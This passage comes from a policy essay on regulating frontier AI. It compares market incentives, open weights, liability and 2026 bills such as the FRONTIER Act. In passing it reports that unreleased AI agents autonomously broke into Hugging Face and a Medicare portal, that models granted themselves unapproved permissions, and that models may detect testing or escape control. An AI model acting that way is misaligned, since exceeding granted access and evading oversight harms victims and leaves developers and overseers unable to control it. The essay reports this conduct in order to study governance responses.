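Estimates of the worst case rely on judgement because there is no record of such accidents to calculate from. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares trying to build superintelligence to Russian roulette. Other experts think such fears rest on a mistaken idea of how technology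 changes society, so the table records only the disagreement.

### How few developers there are

The case for agreement among firms depends on there being few of them. In late 2026 the leading American developers were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with Meta and xAI close behind. The heads of all five signed the White House accord. Nvidia, the other signatory, mainly supplies chips.

Most potential competitors can't afford to develop a leading AI model, which Bengio and colleagues say costs hundreds of millions of dollars. They estimate that costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The leading companies also use internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell, which helps them stay ahead.

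The cost of matching an existing AI model falls over time, even as the cost of building the most advanced one rises. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that trend continued and the price of computing stayed the same, matching a model that costs $500 million to train today would cost about $63 million in two years.

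| | Today | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model at the frontier of the day | $500 million | $6.1 billion | $75 billion |
| Training a model as good as today's | $500 million | $63 million | $8 million |

Few companies could afford the costs in the first row for four years, while thousands could afford the last figure in the second. Both rows extend past trends, and either trend may slow, but the trends would have to change a great deal to close the gap between the rows. So the number of firms at the frontier can stay small, or even shrink, while the number that can build any particular dangerous capability keeps growing.

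Most people won't need to train a model themselves, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the best of these open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. Both estimates predate the models of late 2026, and the lag in a dangerous skill such as hacking may differ from the average.

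If the lag is between three months and a year, an agreement among the leading developers to withhold a capability keeps it off the market for about that long. To last longer, the agreement has to include the developers who publish their weights, many of them Chinese. In the repeated game described earlier, every added firm makes an agreement harder to keep. The problem is harder than in that game, because a person with a downloaded copy, unlike a firm, has no future profits to lose.

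Publishing a model's weights also makes its release permanent, because the developer cannot deactivate copies on other people's computers. By contrast, OpenAI could deactivate and lock away the unreleased model that took part in the July attack, much as an airline grounds a plane.

Open weights have helped defenders too. When Hugging Face began to analyse the attack, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the work because it involved malicious software. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face would have been worse off if the market had offered only a few closed models.

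When there are few suppliers, one fault can also spread widely, which is the danger that worries insurers. Bengio and colleagues point out that a few models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education.

### Pressure to move fast

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the market failure that this history would lead us to expect, in which companies have too little reason to prevent harm to third parties and may lose customers if they delay a model for more testing. Bengio and colleagues add that responsibility is often divided among the company that trains a model, the one that builds a product from it and the one that uses it, so it is uncertain whether existing liability law is suitable.

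More than a hundred experts contributed to or advised on the report, and over thirty countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report is good evidence that concern about these incentives is widely shared, but it doesn't measure how much safety companies give up, and it appeared in February 2026, before the break-ins.

The evidence on the other side is that buyers press developers for reliable models and that developers have held back products and training, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Bloomberg Law advises companies to seek indemnities from their AI suppliers and to limit what AI systems can access. It also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that models had been seen "granting themselves permissions they had not been given". A business customer that reads this has good reason to ask questions before buying, but it will ask about the product on sale, and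 the break-ins came from systems that were still in the laboratory.

### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will change the world about as fast as electricity or the internet did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish improvements in AI models from the adoption of those models in daily work. Adoption takes decades because organisations, habits and laws change slowly, and people are especially slow to trust a new system where a mistake could kill. Society therefore has time to notice and deal with harms.

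Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can prevent most misuse. A model can't distinguish a salesman's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but an email filter or a bank can still stop the fraud. They would put more effort into defences like these. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on those companies' safeguards. They expect regulators to keep setting rules for particular uses of AI, so their view isn't a case for markets alone. Kapoor helped write the international report, and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers.

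The Hugging Face attack supports part of their argument. The company's own defences caught the intruder, and within about a week it knew who had caused the harm and that they could easily pay. Delangue's request for computing power looks like the kind of private bargain Coase described, backed by the possibility of a lawsuit. He didn't sue, but that doesn't prove the law would have failed him.

It is less clear whether the law would have worked. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that the same acts by a person would probably have broken America's main anti-hacking statute. The statute is hard to apply here because no person directed the acts. The analysis also finds that Britain's 1990 computer misuse law may not cover someone who carelessly releases a system that goes on to hack. These doubts concern criminal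 law. A victim suing for negligence doesn't have to prove that anyone intended harm, but no court has yet decided such a case.

The break-ins are harder to reconcile with the claim that slow adoption gives society time, because they didn't depend on adoption. The models did their damage before OpenAI had sold them to anyone, or while OpenAI was using them in ways that it did not sell, and the organisations they broke into had not decided to rely on them.

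### Foreign competition

The most common argument in Washington against binding rules is that China would not follow them. According to CityNews, President Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition and resists anything that might hold it back. A country that restrains its own developers risks falling behind less careful rivals, as a careful firm does, but there is no court or regulator above countries to restrain the others.

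Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that dropping safety rules wouldn't give a country a lasting lead. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and he sees little sense in giving up safety for a lead that disappears that quickly. He adds that clear rules can attract investment, but his examples come largely from environmental law, and it is uncertain how well they apply to AI.

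The speed at which rivals catch up can also support the opposite conclusion. If a foreign rival is six months behind and both sides improve at the same pace, a six-month pause uses up the whole lead. In the race model, the leader takes less care as its lead shrinks, so a government that is losing its lead will be tempted to relax its rules just as the models become more dangerous. American companies that voluntarily agreed to slow down together could also lose ground to Chinese ones.

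Bans on leaded petrol could spread one country at a time over several decades because each country that banned it had cleaner air whether or not its neighbours did the same. Acting alone is less effective against a dangerous AI model, since a country that bans one is still exposed to copies and rivals abroad. Australia, for example, had no part in training the agent that entered its Medicare portal. Bengio and colleagues also warn that firms may move to avoid strict rules, but they note that international agreements have drawbacks too, including slow negotiations and less room for countries to experiment.

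National rules can address some dangers better than others. American law could do little about a criminal who downloads a Chinese model. But American companies were responsible for all of the 2026 break-ins described here. A rule requiring those companies to contain their models during tests, monitor them as they run and report escapes promptly would have applied to every break-in, whatever China did.

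## Laws and proposals for frontier AI, judged by the evidence

To prevent the 2026 break-ins, a rule would have had to apply while developers were still testing their models. Most of the law in force in December 2026 either applies once a model is on offer or requires little more than documents and reports.

### What binds developers now

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and restrict the model or order it off the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, which would be $600 million for a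 company with revenue of $20 billion. But the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in Europe, so the Commission has less power over a model that is still in an American laboratory.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety plan and follow it, send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or one day if lives are in danger. They don't need approval to release a model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

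New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) gives the act's effective date as 1 January 2027. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before a federal draft appeared in June, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

The federal government relies on voluntary testing. Under an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, agencies are to set up a scheme in which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing or approval. The Surgeon General's voluntary limit on lead in petrol is a worrying precedent, because it was set at about the level refiners already used.

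The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating several leading AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the agency to demand documents and testimony from executives (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). A company that publishes a safety promise and breaks it may be deceiving its customers, so the FTC could enforce some voluntary commitments. Its consumer protection powers are less suited to helping a third party whose systems an AI agent has hacked.

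### Making it easier to sue

Two bills in Congress would strengthen liability by letting victims sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). They are the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan. A White House task force is considering how existing liability law could apply.

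These bills would remove some of the legal doubt about whether a company is responsible for a break-in that no person ordered. Victims would still have to find out who did it, and the developer would have to be able to pay. The steamboat law of 1838 also made negligence easier to prove, but few victims sued, partly because the typical owner had little money. Today's largest developers can pay far more than a steamboat owner could. Identifying the culprit is a bigger obstacle, since both Hugging Face and Services Australia learned who had broken in only because OpenAI told them. A right to sue would therefore be much more useful if combined with a duty to tell victims.

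### Government review before release

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make government testing compulsory. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a new or substantially modified model before releasing it, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days to do this, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

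The 1938 drug law had almost the same design, with a 60-day deadline for the FDA, and it helped keep thalidomide off the American market. But it didn't stop the company that applied to sell the drug from handing out "experimental" tablets before it was approved. The AI bill has a similar gap, because a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it. The 2026 break-ins came from systems in testing, training or internal use.

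Government review works only if the tests reveal the danger, even in models that can detect that they are being tested, and if the reviewers check the company's claims. With OxyContin and the Boeing 737 MAX, agencies had the power to check a claim and didn't use it. Gottheimer argues that outside testing companies lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The NSA may also be unable to examine every major model in 30 days, in which case the deadline would favour the developer.

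Under full licensing, a developer would have to satisfy an agency before going ahead, however long that took, as the owner of a nuclear plant does. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further: it would pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists and bar the release of superintelligence altogether. Licensing has a good safety record in American nuclear power, where a plant stays in one place and changes slowly, but it also helped make reactors too expensive to build. An AI developer may change its model every few weeks, so an agency could cause long delays if it reviewed every change and could miss a dangerous one if it didn't.

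### A court order to halt a model

Anthropic has drafted its own AI safety bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill.

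The government could then halt the model only if the Department of Commerce persuaded a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to order it. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

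Anthropic's design resembles the 1906 drug law, which let officials act against a medicine only after it was on sale and only on specified grounds. Officials still recovered nearly all of the poisonous elixir of 1937 because they could trace the bottles. A court order would work as well against a model that runs on its developer's computers, but it would come too late for one whose weights thousands of people had downloaded. The design therefore depends on the evaluators seeing the danger early and the judge acting quickly.

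### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the U.S. *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and sorts their developers by size.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
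| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety plan; register; hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verifier |

The licensed verifier is a private organisation that judges whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. It must report at least every six months, and its work also covers models the developer uses only internally. It can recommend changes but can't order them. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

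A first suspension lasts up to 45 days, and courts generally can't lift it during that time. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after a new finding. The model stops before a judge hears the case, which reverses the order in Anthropic's draft. A company that disobeyed would face a fine of up to $10 million a day. That is about 6% of what Anthropic earned per day in mid-2026, so the prison term of up to ten years for wilful violators would probably matter more.

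The power to halt a dangerous technology can be valuable and still be used too late. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash but waited for the second. The nuclear regulator acted faster at Peach Bottom, where the plant was plainly breaking the rules. A Commerce Secretary with this power over frontier AI would have to act on a forecast, against some of the country's most valuable companies.

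The reporting rule would have changed the Medicare case if the breach counted as a "loss of control" of the model, a term the bill doesn't define. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so its report would have been due by 15 August. But the report would have gone to the Department of Commerce, and the bill doesn't require the developer to tell the victim.

The bill has two other weaknesses. A laboratory must meet both the revenue and spending tests to face more than the lightest duties, so one with billions from investors and nothing to sell would escape the rest. The new official in charge of AI security could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today will take about an eighth as many in two years, and will then fall outside the law.

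### Competing private regulators

The FRONTIER Act's verifiers resemble an idea that the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) describes it as a regulatory market. The state sets the outcome it wants and leaves the methods to several private regulators that it licenses. Every developer must choose one of these regulators and obey its rules. For example, the state might require that a model make it no easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Each regulator would then devise its own tests and safeguards to meet that standard.

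Hadfield thinks governments lack the knowledge to write technical rules for AI, because developers hold most of that knowledge and there is no settled science of testing. Private regulators that compete to regulate well could raise money, hire experts and invent better tests. They would also have a reason to keep the burden on developers low.

Private regulators might compete for customers by being lenient. Hadfield answers that a private regulator loses all its customers if the state takes away its licence, and that the state can do this because other regulators can take over the work. Rivals would also have a reason to expose one another's failings. By contrast, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision, has no competitors, so closing it would leave nobody to do its job.

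The threat of losing its licence deters a regulator from being lenient only if the state is likely enough to notice. Suppose the licence is worth $500 million in future profits and lenient rules would bring in another $20 million a year. If only a disaster would reveal the leniency, and leniency makes a disaster one percentage point more likely each year, the expected loss is $5 million a year, so leniency is profitable. If the state repeats some of the tests and would catch a lenient regulator one year in ten, the expected loss is $50 million a year, which is more than the regulator gains.

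A regulatory market suits frequent harms, such as crashes by self-driving cars, better than rare catastrophes. A model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and a model twice as dangerous still has an 82% chance. The government can't tell a good private regulator from a bad one in that time by results alone. Hadfield accepts that the design depends on the government's ability to supervise the private regulators.

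Outside checks have a mixed record. Steamboat inspectors competed for fees under the Act of 1838, and owners could look for a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies recognised by the American government gave top ratings to mortgage investments that later failed. The sellers of those investments had paid for the ratings, and the largest agencies kept their recognition afterwards. Private boiler inspection worked better. Many states accepted inspections by insurers, who lost money when a boiler they had passed exploded.

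The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers no such stake. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. This exception gives verifiers a reason to put their worries in writing.

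Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still choose and pay its verifier. The government could order repeat checks, one of the safeguards that worked in the Indian experiment on pollution auditors, but the Act doesn't include the experiment's random assignment of auditors or payment from a common fund. Taking away a verifier's licence might also be hard. If half a dozen developers provided enough work for only two or three verifiers, closing one could leave a developer unable to comply with the law.

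### One risk under each design

To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of doing $100 billion of harm to third parties. The developer can pay $20 billion before it goes bankrupt, victims always sue successfully, and safeguards costing $300 million a year would halve the risk.

| Yearly cost | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, paid by the developer | $0 | $300 million |
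| Damages the developer expects to pay | $200 million | $100 million |
| Expected harm that nobody pays for | $800 million | $400 million |
| Total | $1 billion | $800 million |

The safeguards are worth having, but they raise the developer's own costs from $200 million to $400 million, so the developer leaves them out when liability is the only rule it faces. The designs differ in who could make the developer add them.

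| Design | Who could stop the release | When |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone, or the June order | The developer | Whenever it chooses |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | If the model breaks European rules, and only in Europe |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | If it finishes its review on time and the developer rejects its advice |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | If the government proves a near-term risk of a listed kind |
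| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | If the risk is "imminent" |
| Regulatory market | The developer's private regulator | If the model misses the state's target |
| Full licensing | A public agency | Until the developer satisfies it |

A 1% yearly risk would be hard to judge under several of these designs. The harm is a hundred times the $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's draft, but a judge might not call the risk near-term. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending", which could be read to cover almost any serious danger or only one about to occur.

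The verifier's standard in the FRONTIER Act is also too weak for this case. It requires that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the model's benefits were $1.5 billion a year, they would exceed the $1 billion of expected harm, and the model would pass without the safeguards, even though the safeguards would prevent $500 million of harm for $300 million. A better test would be whether any further precaution is worth its cost, as in the economics of accident law.

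If the disaster happened, the developer would pay $20 billion and the victims would bear the other $80 billion, no matter which body had approved the release. The FRONTIER Act sets no money aside for victims, and the published summaries of the other bills mention none. The $2 billion insurance requirement that Trout proposed would barely change the result. The nuclear industry's pool has limits, but it gives victims a source of money besides the company that had the accident.

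### Who overrides whom

Much of the debate in Washington has been about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the act's targets.

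The technology industry argues that fifty sets of rules would slow AI down. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a trade group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue that the group's economist expects from faster AI adoption, based on his own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, not only those on frontier AI. The frontier laws are similar and apply to a few very large companies, so complying with all of them should cost relatively little.

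Opponents fear losing existing protections. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said an earlier draft would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Some state Republicans agree. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah legislator's frontier bill cleared a committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

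A more practical problem is that the FRONTIER Act would limit state law as soon as it was enacted, but very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed the first one. If the bill became law in mid-2027, that requirement would probably start in 2029. An evaluation institute quoted by Capitol Releases supports the bill but wants state laws to remain until their federal replacements are ready.

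On 19 November Trahan proposed a compromise that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws qualify. Still, a federal minimum would keep developers from seeking out a lenient state, without stopping states from requiring stricter protections.

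### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Lau and colleagues say Trahan may go ahead with a stricter FRONTIER Act without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

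The result makes an override of stronger state laws much less likely and hearings on AI companies almost certain, but it doesn't guarantee a new safety law. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes, or eleven to overturn a presidential veto. Trump's administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping AI legislation.

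A bipartisan bill could get past these obstacles. In September, three senators, including the Republican majority leader, were drafting one that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and would let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in court. The senators had not settled how much power the government should have (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats will hold 30 governorships, so states may act first.

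### Do safety rules protect the leading firms?

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned that large AI companies may use safety concerns to win regulations that act as a "moat" against competitors. He prefers to enforce existing law. His warning is more plausible because Anthropic chose to write its own bill, and because federal control of American airline routes kept new companies out of that industry for forty years.

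When regulation puts small firms at a disadvantage, it is usually because a fixed cost takes up more of their budget. Suppose an audit and the related paperwork cost $20 million a year. That is 6% of yearly development spending for a company that just reaches the FRONTIER Act's second tier, and 0.6% for one that just reaches the third. But a company that can spend $1 billion in three years is not a small business, and the law wouldn't cover most start-ups. The cost of training a leading model is a far bigger barrier to newcomers than the cost of an audit.

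Safety rules have also been less useful to established firms than controls on prices and routes, as the history of airlines and nuclear power shows. Leading AI companies could gain more from a weak law that blocks stronger ones. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws and prevent every federal agency except the Department of Commerce from suspending a model. This would protect Anthropic and the other leading developers from stricter officials.

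Exempting smaller developers answers Ferguson's objection but reduces safety somewhat, because the firms just behind the leaders may soon build models as dangerous as the worst of today's. A rule based on what a model can do, rather than how much its developer earns, would cover those firms. But the newcomers Ferguson wants to protect would then have to pay for testing, unless the government did.
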